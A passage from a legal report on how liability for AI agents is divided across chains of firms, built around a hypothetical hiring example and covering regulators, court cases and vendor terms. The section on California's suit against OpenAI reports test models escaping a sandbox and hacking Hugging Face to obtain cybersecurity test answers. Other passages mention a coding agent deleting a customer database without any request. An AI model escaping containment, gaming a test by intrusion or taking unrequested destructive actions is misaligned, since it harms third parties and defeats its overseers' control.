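Whether financial regulation applies to a company depends on what the company does. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that a technology company could come under financial regulation if its agent arranges borrowing, facilitates payments or makes investment decisions for consumers. A company in B's position could then have to comply with rules meant for banks, whatever role its contract gives it.

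This avoids the argument over who deployed what, but responsibility can still be unclear. Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, which warns that delegation to agents may leave the regulator unable to identify who is actually responsible.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, put technical controls in place, and equip its users to act responsibly.

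The organisation that deploys the agent and the people who oversee the agent remain accountable for what it does. Inside the organisation, the framework gives separate tasks to senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users. Outside it, the framework distinguishes model developers, companies that supply agent systems, and companies that supply tools or host MCP servers, but does not assign each a fixed share of responsibility. Under the framework, the deploying organisation should settle matters such as security, performance and data protection in its contracts, and check that suppliers offer the controls it needs, such as narrow access keys and logs of tool calls. If they don't, it should reconsider the deployment or restrict what the agent can access.

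In the hiring example, this gives A a useful list of things to demand from B. It helps less with C, D and E, because A has no contract with them and B's agent may have found D during the task. A can require B to pass the terms along the chain, but a small employer that buys a standard subscription will probably have to accept B's terms.

Singapore's binding data protection law, the Personal Data Protection Act, is firmer. It calls a processor a "data intermediary" and gives an organisation the same obligations for data that an intermediary processes on its behalf as if the organisation had processed the data itself. A could not excuse the people-search disclosure just because B's software made the call, but A could still argue that B was no longer acting on A's behalf.

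### Several organisations that each deploy one part

The idea that the deploying organisation answers for its agent is most useful against the excuse that the agent decided alone. It also helps customers know whom to approach when they can see only one business. But in the hiring example, A deploys the hiring agent and D probably deploys the background-check agent, so the rule applies to both firms and leaves unclear which of them answers for the false conviction.

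One could hold A responsible for how its agent used the report and D for what the report contained. This is fair when one side clearly made the error, but it fails when the harm comes from the interaction between the agents. For example, D may have reported a "possible match", a reasonable description of weak evidence, and B's agent may have treated it as a conviction because B had never agreed with D what the phrase meant. Reed and colleagues say that a firm may be unaware of a risk it is supposed to manage because of this kind of interaction, or because suppliers withhold what they know for commercial reasons. They argue that it makes no legal sense to hold one member of such a chain responsible for the whole outcome.

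Data protection law suggests a way around that objection. Under Article 82, a person who suffers damage from unlawful processing can claim compensation, and each controller or processor that is responsible for any of the damage is liable for all of it. A firm is exempt if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares from them. The applicant could therefore claim the full amount from A, and A, B and D could argue among themselves about what "possible match" meant. Each firm would bear the cost according to its part in the damage, as Reed and colleagues want, but the applicant would not have to work out the shares first.

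The applicant must still show that somebody broke the GDPR and that damage followed, and a mistaken report is not automatically unlawful if D took reasonable care over accuracy. Article 82 also covers only the processing of personal data. Suppose a shop's agent quotes a price with a delivery charge to a customer's personal agent, which leaves out the charge when it asks the customer to approve the purchase. Under the CMA's approach, the shop is responsible for its own agent, and the personal agent's supplier is responsible for the personal agent. A copy of the messages between the agents would show where the charge was left out. Without that copy, each company can blame the other's agent, and the customer has no general right to claim the whole loss from either company.

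## Statutes and court cases in the United States and Canada

The United States has no general AI law and no national equivalent of the GDPR. If the rejected payroll applicant lived there, the outcome would depend on state statutes, older laws about discrimination, hacking and consumer protection, and a few court cases about AI, most of them unfinished. Canada has one small decision that lawyers often cite.

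### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was among the first broad state laws on AI. It divided the duties for "high-risk" systems between developers, which build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, which use one. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give deployers documentation, and deployers had to manage the system's risks, assess its impact and notify the people it affected. This resembles the EU's division between providers and deployers.

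Colorado has not enforced those duties. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* reports that the start date was delayed from February to 30 June 2026. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. President Trump had singled out Colorado in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement in the state senate, conceding that the 2024 version was "pretty aggressive".

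The replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI Act covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The 2024 Act is not repealed until that day, so it may technically have applied since 30 June 2026, but as of early December nobody is enforcing either version.

The new law keeps the two roles but gives them fewer duties. It no longer requires impact assessments, a risk management policy or reports to the attorney general, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that it also drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination. The law now covers automated technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about a job, a home, a loan or another listed matter. Ranking and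 scoring candidates both qualify.

#### Who has which role

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a developer as a firm that develops, sells or licenses such technology. A firm that develops a component meant for it is also a developer, unless somebody integrated the component without the firm's actual knowledge. B is therefore a developer, and so is D, which sells reports that employers use to make hiring decisions. Lab C is not a developer if it doesn't know that B has built a hiring product on its model, which gives C a reason not to ask its customers what they are doing.

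Colorado's law defines a deployer as a person doing business in the state that "deploys" covered technology, and does not define "deploys". A clearly deploys the hiring agent, but the definition does not settle who deploys D's agent. EU law does provide a test, "authority", though it is hard to apply to that question.

This matters because the developer's main duty is to inform deployers. A developer must describe its product's intended uses, training data and known limitations, explain how to monitor it, and give notice of important updates. D must give this information to whoever deploys its agent, which could be A, a company D may never have dealt with. If D is the only deployer of its own agent, it has no one else to inform. The law imposes no general duty on developers to inform each other, so B would need a contract with D to find out how often D's agent mismatches names.

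The rejected applicant is better protected, because A must describe the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days. On request, A must also give the product's name, its developer and the sources of the personal data, as far as B has supplied them. B must supply what A reasonably needs to do this, which should include the fact that the conviction came from D. The applicant can then ask A to correct the data and have a trained person reconsider the decision, although A must offer that review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, compared with six months for logs under the EU's AI Act.

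#### Who can sue, and for what

An applicant can't sue A for failing to send the notice, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

The law is more useful to people who already have a discrimination claim under other Colorado law, because it confirms that they can sue developers as well as deployers. A court must divide fault between the two according to their relative contributions, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. A contract clause that makes one firm pay for the other's own discrimination is void, with an exception that protects developers from uses they did not intend.

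Relative fault is close to what Reed and colleagues recommend, but it can be hard on claimants. Unlike Article 82 of the GDPR, Colorado's new law does not create a right to collect the full amount from one responsible firm, though it preserves that right where existing law provides it.

### California's AB 316

California took a narrower approach with AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the statute, summarizing an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

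The statute removes a defense but does not create liability, so an applicant who sues B must still prove negligence, discrimination or some other wrong. B can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the error, or show that another firm was at fault.

In a chain of firms, the important defence is that another party was at fault. B can't blame its own agent, but it can say that D supplied a false report, and D can reply that E's connector supplied the wrong date of birth. AB 316 allows both arguments because they blame another firm, not the software's autonomy. The statute would matter more if B argued that D's agent had made an unpredictable mistake that nobody could have prevented. Whether B could argue this depends on whether B "used" D's agent, which is much like the EU's question of who deploys it.

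### The FTC and the White House

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has not made a rule about agents. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", as Brinsa quotes him, at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He said that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody wonders what to do about the tool.

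Chairman Ferguson also said that companies had described systems slipping out of human control, but that their audit trails later showed the systems following instructions. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, adds that Ferguson thought the FTC's power over companies that hide data breaches might extend to AI developers. Hennis argues that the reasoning applies to whoever gave the instruction, which will often be the customer's own staff.

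Ferguson is right that calling software "rogue" explains little, but comparing it to a tool works best when someone asked for the harmful act. In the PocketOS case, an audit trail would show a deletion that no person had requested. In the hiring example, the recruiter, B's system prompt and D's report all contributed to the rejection, so "the instruction" does not identify one firm.

FTC chairman Ferguson also does not appear to think that makers are always liable. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake reviews. According to Brinsa's summary, he argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product unlawfully. On that view, C would rarely be liable for what B builds.

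Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that reports confirmed a formal FTC inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. He expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to work as an unwritten national standard requiring companies to log who authorised a task and within what limits.

The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this from a Bloomberg article, along with similar views from David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

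This policy works only if existing law makes somebody liable, and several lawyers doubt that it does. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main national hacking law, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an agent breaks into a server on its own initiative, possibly nobody intended the access. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm agreed at a Senate hearing that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators but said that hacking laws are badly suited to reaching them. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston and fears that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps, especially for model developers.

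The objection is strongest for hacking. Negligence and consumer protection claims generally don't require intent, and they cover much of what goes wrong with ordinary business agents. Stanciuc notes that even in those cases, it is unclear whether to blame the company that built the model or the business that used it. Two proposals in Congress would put more responsibility on developers. A proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make them liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

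### What "agent" means in the law of agency

In the law of agency, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act on behalf of another person or company, the principal, and under the principal's control. For example, a real estate agent might sign a lease for a landlord. If the agent acts within the authority it has been given, its acts bind the principal. An agent who wrongs somebody is usually liable alongside the principal.

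Software can't be an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program can't agree to act for anyone, owe a duty of loyalty or pay compensation. The company that makes or runs it can do all three, so the company can be an agent. B's hiring agent is therefore not A's agent in law, but B may be.

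If B's software is only A's instrument, like a spreadsheet, A alone made the decision, but if B is A's agent, an applicant may be able to sue both.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. The airline refused the refund.

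Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had been negligent in not making sure the chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

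Air Canada said that it would comply, so the decision is final, but it does not bind other courts. The case involved only one firm and one customer, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether a supplier had built the chatbot badly or whether the airline could recover the money from that supplier. The principle applies well to A if the applicant sues A over something B's agent wrote in A's name, but it does not establish who should be held responsible for D's report.

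### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley says he applied for over 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday argued that the laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and that it was not his employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case continue because those laws also cover an employer's agents. If employers had handed Workday the traditional task of screening applicants, Workday could be liable for how it screened them. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

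The ruling distinguishes Workday's products from a spreadsheet that filters applicants by an employer's own rule, which is just a tool. According to the complaint, Workday's products recommended some candidates and rejected others. The court has since confirmed that the agent theory covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening by criteria that an employer chose, according to Strydom (2026) in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*.

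That distinction seems right, but it is hard to apply to a single rejected applicant. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares an employer's job posting with an applicant's CV and reports a strong, good, fair or low match. A rejection may depend both on the employer, which writes the posting and decides what to do with a low match, and on Workday, which determines what counts as one.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join Mobley's age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. A June 2026 ruling left Workday facing claims that its software unlawfully screened out applicants to other companies (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

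On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the applicants' request to proceed as a full class action and asked the court to break up the group of applicants with age claims. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also argued that two companies had built the disputed features and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The court will hear the class action request on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent of its customers or whether its tools discriminate.

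To belong to the age group in the Workday case, an applicant must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence that it did. The proof may be in the employers' accounts, but the court refused to order Workday to hand over that data because it belongs to the employers and Workday is not free to access it. Applicants may therefore be able to sue Workday but have to get the evidence from hundreds of employers who are not defendants.

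### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a shopping agent that logs in to a user's Amazon account, at the user's request, to browse and buy things. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues. As PYMNTS summarises the ruling, the user's permission was not enough, because Amazon had not authorised the agent's access.

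Perplexity had argued publicly that its assistant acts for the user and should have the same permissions as the user. This is a sensible description of the product, since a person who sends a friend to a shop does not expect the shop to treat the friend as an intruder. Under agency law, Perplexity could be the user's agent, just as Workday might be an employer's.

But a customer's authority to act does not include permission to enter somebody else's property. A customer can authorise a courier to collect a parcel, and the shop can still refuse to admit that courier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, similarly held that an outside company could not rely on its users' consent once Facebook had told it to stay off the site. On this approach, Perplexity can act for the user and still be the one that accesses Amazon's computers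 without permission.

The intent problem that Ohm raised is also smaller in Perplexity's case, because Perplexity designed its product to log in to such accounts. Nobody at PocketOS or Cursor, by contrast, meant for an agent to use a stray token.

By June 2026 the case was before the Ninth Circuit. If the ruling stands, it would let platforms block outside agents that the platforms' customers want to use. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that platforms could use this power to protect their advertising revenue and reduce consumers' choice. The ruling could also affect the hiring example. If A keeps its job applications on a recruitment platform that prohibits automated access, and gives B's agent a staff login, A's consent might not protect B from a claim by the platform, even though the applications are A's own records.

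### People of California v. OpenAI Foundation

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns agents that no customer was using. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

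Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco on 16 November. It describes about 700 agents attacking the platform for roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. The dispute is over what the company knew and told the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also alleges that, during experiments and training, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards that it builds into its public products. *California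 sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. It wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money and profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. For these claims, Bonta generally does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. The state's accusations are mostly about the company's own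 choices, such as testing dangerous models without enough supervision, so blaming the AI would be a weak defence even without AB 316.

OpenAI clearly deployed the agents, since it built the models, ran them and chose the test. But laws that assign duties by role would barely apply. Colorado's new statute covers technology that influences decisions about individuals, and it excludes firms that develop such technology solely for research. Hugging Face had not bought anything or accepted a task from OpenAI's agents, so it had no contract through which to demand safeguards or logs. The case may establish how carefully a lab must supervise its own models, but it is less likely to guide cases involving a chain of firms that all chose to take part.

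### What the courts have decided so far

Only *Moffatt* is over, and no court in these cases has had to divide responsibility between two firms whose AI agents worked on the same task:

| Case | Decision so far | Status in late 2026 | Handovers in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline answers for its chatbot's false statement | Final, but not binding on other courts | One, from a customer to the company's own chatbot |
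| *Mobley v. Workday* | Applicants may sue the vendor as the employers' agent | Preliminary, with no finding of discrimination | One, from an employer to its vendor's software |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | A user's permission does not replace Amazon's | Preliminary injunction, on appeal when last reported in June | One, from the shopping agent to Amazon's website |
| *People of California v. OpenAI Foundation* | None | Filed on 16 November | None, because nobody delegated a task to or from Hugging Face |

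Frankfurt Kurnit expects disputes over chains of agents from several vendors but says they have not fully emerged. Until then, lawyers have to extend existing legal reasoning, and *Mobley* is the most useful case for the hiring example.

### Applying the Workday reasoning to B and D

B is easier to treat as A's agent than Workday is to treat as its customers' agent. Workday says its customers make the decisions, but B's product removed the applicant from the shortlist and sent the rejection before anyone at A saw the file. A handed over a traditional part of hiring, and B's software performed all of it.

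The result depends on who wrote the rule. If A set the agent to reject anyone with a fraud conviction, B could argue that its software only applied the employer's criterion. If B's standing instructions told the model to treat a possible match as a conviction, B made that choice and should be held responsible for it. The configuration records would probably show whether A or B wrote the rule.

An applicant has a weaker argument based on D's position. A never asked D to do anything, so D can be A's agent only through B. Agency law allows this if D is a subagent, a person whom an agent appoints, with the principal's authority, to do part of the principal's work. A asked for background checks and bought a product that selects suppliers, which arguably gave B authority to appoint D. B would then be responsible to A for D's conduct.

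But a legal agent must also act under the principal's control. D decides for itself which sources to search and how to match names, so it looks more like an independent business selling a report. The distinction in *Mobley* also suggests that D is not a legal agent, since a firm that reports a court record is not choosing between candidates. D would be closer to being one if its AI agent returned a verdict such as "do not hire", or a trust score that B's AI agent used to rank people.

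Both arguments are also limited because *Mobley* is about discrimination, and confusing two people with the same name is not in itself discrimination. The applicant would need evidence of discrimination, for example that D's matching wrongly attributes convictions to people in one ethnic group much more often than to others.

The applicant has a better claim under an older statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It covers companies that compile reports on people for employers, and D very probably qualifies. D must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and people can sue if it negligently fails to do so. Even when an agent picks D in the middle of a task, D may supply a report for hiring only after whoever obtains it has certified that the applicant received notice and gave written permission.

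The Act also applies to A. Before an employer rejects someone because of such a report, it must give that person a copy and a description of their rights. This duty falls on whoever uses the report to make the decision, so A has it even if it has never heard of D. B's agent sent the rejection without first sending either document. If it had sent the report first, the applicant could have pointed out the mistake while still on the shortlist.

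## Terms of service and the EU Product Liability Directive

The firms in a chain can assign some of the responsibility by contract where statutes and courts leave it unassigned. Most customers accept standard terms, which usually place the risk of an agent's actions on the customer.

Grok Bot, an agent platform from SpaceXSI (the new name of Elon Musk's xAI), is a clear example. It can use websites and connected accounts, and its phone call feature became widely available in early November 2026. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes a call that the user Peter Yang shared online. Yang's bot negotiated with the internet provider Comcast for about 25 minutes, turned down three offers of extra services, and asked for his approval before accepting a cheaper deal.

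### The "caller of record"

Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* govern this service. Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, is now an affiliate of SpaceXSI. Section 2.7 makes the customer the "caller of record" and "solely responsible" for every call. The customer must comply with telephone laws, obtain consent from the people it calls, and indemnify the vendor (cover its costs) for claims that others bring over the calls. Customers also agree to receive calls from other people's bots.

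For phone calls, this is less harsh than it sounds. According to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*, users must approve each call before it starts, can follow a live transcript, and can join or hang up. Calls can now come from the user's own verified number instead of a temporary one. A user who approves a call to Comcast and watches the transcript has more control than employer A's recruiter, who sees only a shortlist.

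But the label does not determine who broke the law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a US statute, restricts calls in an artificial voice to mobile and home numbers without the recipient's consent. The Federal Communications Commission has asked who took the steps needed to place a call, and who was so closely involved that they should count as having placed it. SpaceXSI's software does the dialling, so the recipient of an unlawful call could try to sue SpaceXSI, whatever the user had agreed to. SpaceXSI could then use the indemnity to recover what it paid from the user, if the user has the money.

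Section 2.2 of the contract makes the customer responsible for what it or its users requested or permitted, including what the bot does by itself within the access they gave it. Section 2.4 removes that limit and makes the customer responsible for all the bot's actions, whether or not the customer "intended, anticipated, or authorized" them, unless the vendor's gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused the loss. The PocketOS founder's defence that nobody gave the agent its token would be a good argument under section 2.2, but it would not help under section 2.4.

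Customers must also arrange "appropriate human review" before the bot deletes data or makes legal commitments. But under section 2.3, the vendor is not liable when its own approval controls fail to stop an action. A customer who relies on the approval screen therefore bears the loss if the screen never appears.

Section 4 warns that one user's bots may share files, login details and memory, and that customers must not treat them as separate for security purposes. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that the bank balances and spending of a chief executive, Shane Mac, appeared in his company's Slack after his agents shared one cloud computer. People who set up one bot for banking and another for office messages could easily assume they are separate. However, Section 2.4 preserves the vendor's data protection obligations.

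The best defence of these terms is that the customer chooses the task and the permissions, and that a vendor charging $30 a month cannot insure every deal its bots make. That justifies making customers answer for their own instructions, but it is a poor reason to make them answer for other firms' models or for defects in software that only the vendor can inspect. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reports that Musk planned to use whichever system was most likely to give the best outcome. The user would be responsible for the result without having chosen the model.

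### How other terms divide the risk

The *Grok Bot Terms* supplement the customer's existing agreement. For an individual, that may be SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which limits the company's liability to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. After a year at $30 a month, the maximum would be $360. The agreement also excludes anything an employee tells the user, so a support worker's assurance that the bot always asks before signing a contract would not count. European consumers get better terms, under which SpaceXSI accepts responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses and does not limit its liability where the law forbids it.

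Lab C's position resembles that of a company selling access to a model under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The customer must judge whether the model's output suits its purpose and needs human review. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that their use of the model infringes intellectual property, but not against claims that an output was false or harmful. The promise does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from combining the model with other firms' technology, as a hiring agent does. For products still in testing, the liability cap under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* is $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less.

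Directories of tools accept even less responsibility. A developer who lists an MCP server with Anthropic must indemnify Anthropic against claims related to the software or to "users' interactions with it". Anthropic may test the software but does not have to monitor it. Its listing rules give users some protection by requiring connectors in finance, law, medicine and insurance to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, but this list of fields does not include hiring. MCP Market, an independent directory, makes users "solely responsible" for safeguards and human oversight of the servers they connect.

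| Terms | Who answers for what the AI does | Third-party tools | Indemnity | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grok Bot Terms* | The customer | At the customer's risk | Customer covers claims over phone calls | Vendor pays only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| SpaceXSI, consumer | The user | Their own terms apply | User covers claims related to using the service | $100 or the sums paid, with exceptions and different rules in Europe |
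| Anthropic, commercial | The customer must check outputs before using them | Anthropic is not responsible | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; customer covers claims over its inputs and misuse | Fees paid in the past 12 months, but no cap on indemnities |
| Anthropic, directory | The tool's developer | The directory exists to list them | Developer covers claims related to the tool | None stated |

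Some of these clauses conflict. SpaceXSI also lets users share bots they have built. Under SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms* (2026), the bot's creator is solely responsible for what the bot does, but anyone who installs it does so at their own risk. One such bot, Bryan's *PhoneZero Operator*, places phone calls. In its listing, Bryan tries to make the user responsible by writing that the person using it "owns law and vendor terms". If the bot calls someone unlawfully, Bryan and the user could each cite a text to argue that the other is responsible.

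Marketplaces and the services where agents carry out tasks use similar clauses. The cloud company Vercel says in *Updates to legal terms* that its marketplace now counts third-party tools among a customer's authorised users, so their actions bind the customer. ConductAtlas, an archive of legal terms, records a clause under which people who connect an automated system to the grocery service Instacart do so at their own risk. If an assistant orders the wrong food, both its maker and the grocery service could therefore disclaim responsibility to the user.

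### The unpaid loss in the hiring example

Suppose the applicant the hiring agent rejected over a false conviction wins €15,000 from A, which pays vendor B €200 a month on terms like Grok Bot's. B uses C's model on terms like Anthropic's. Firm D sells background reports for €30 each and limits its liability to the price of the report.

A recovers nothing from B unless B was grossly negligent. If B's contract instead capped liability at twelve months' fees, A could recover at most €2,400, leaving it €12,600 short. A has no contract with D, and many legal systems make it hard to sue a stranger in negligence for a purely financial loss.

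B has a contract with D but has lost nothing, because it passed the loss to A. A cannot use that contract, and B has little reason to sue. Even if B did sue, it would recover only €30. A claim against C would also fail if the model had confused two applicants' reports, because C supplied the model "as is" and did not promise accuracy.

A accepted, in general terms, whatever B's agent might do. But A had never heard of D, so it could hardly have priced the risk of D's mistakes, and D's €30 fee was not meant to cover a lost salary. If a court finds that A broke no law, the applicant, who signed none of these contracts, bears the loss.

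Data protection law can close part of this gap. If Article 82 of the GDPR applies, A's right to recover D's share comes from the regulation, so the €30 cap that D agreed with B would not limit it.

Indemnity clauses can also make the customer pay. If the applicant sues B first and B has a clause like the one in SpaceXSI's consumer terms, B can ask A to pay the damages and legal fees. B can do the same if its agent phones a former employer for a reference and somebody sues over the recording, because A would be the caller of record. Colorado's new law will block some of these claims, since it voids clauses that make one firm pay for another's own discrimination.

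Firm E, which hosts the open-source connector, may have made the broadest promise. If it listed the connector in a directory like Anthropic's, it must cover any claim against the directory, however small E is. Anthropic does not negotiate these terms by default, according to its *Partnership FAQ*. The promise protects only the directory, so neither A nor the applicant can claim under it.

B's larger customers could ask for better terms, such as a promise of up to €100,000 in compensation for false background reports, backed by insurance. B would then have a reason to demand the same from D. The EU AI Act requires written agreements on information and technical access, but it does not require them to cover compensation.

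### What a contract cannot do

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that a British lawmaker is suing SpaceXSI over fake images of her created with Grok. SpaceXSI can require its users to answer for what they generate, but a clause they accepted does not remove any claim she has as the person in the images.

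A firm cannot contract out of duties that a statute imposes on it. Consumer law also makes some standard terms unenforceable, which is why disclaimers often apply only "to the fullest extent permitted by law".

### Liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, makes some firms liable for defective products even if nobody was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind. Member states must put the new rules into national law. According to a European Parliament summary, the rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A hiring agent that B launched in 2025 stays under the old rules. But under Recital 40, a substantial modification through an update or continuous learning counts as a new release, so many online agents may soon come under the new rules.

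Software now counts as a product. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists AI systems and software as a service among the products covered, so an agent is covered even if it runs on its vendor's servers. The developer counts as the manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* summary. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning and how connected products might foreseeably affect it.

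#### Makers and component makers

Under Article 8 of the directive, a manufacturer is liable for its own defective product and for any defective component integrated into or connected to it within the manufacturer's control. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

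Liability is joint and several, so the injured person can collect the full amount from any liable firm, which can then claim contributions from the others, as under Article 82 of the GDPR. The one exception is for small software companies. If E is small enough, B can agree in advance not to claim a contribution from it, and E can rely on that agreement.

A deployer is not liable just because it uses a product. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, from the legislative file, lists manufacturers, providers of related services, importers, authorised representatives, fulfilment companies and distributors as "economic operators", but not deployers. A would become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the hiring agent outside B's control and then put it into service. Connecting a background-check agent that B had not planned for might count as a substantial modification,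 as it might under the AI Act. A company that builds an agent for its own use is also a manufacturer.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For a chain of agents, that could require logs from several firms. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) highlights two changes that make proof easier: a duty to disclose evidence and a set of presumptions.

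Once a claimant has shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

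In cases involving agents, the most useful presumption for claimants applies when a defect or causal link remains excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, especially because the technology is complex. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules do not guarantee that evidence exists. A claimant usually has three years to sue, but the AI Act lets firms delete many logs after six months. D could say it has nothing left to disclose, and it is unclear whether a court would treat this as a refusal. The presumption for excessively difficult cases would probably help the claimant more.

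#### Open source and contract terms

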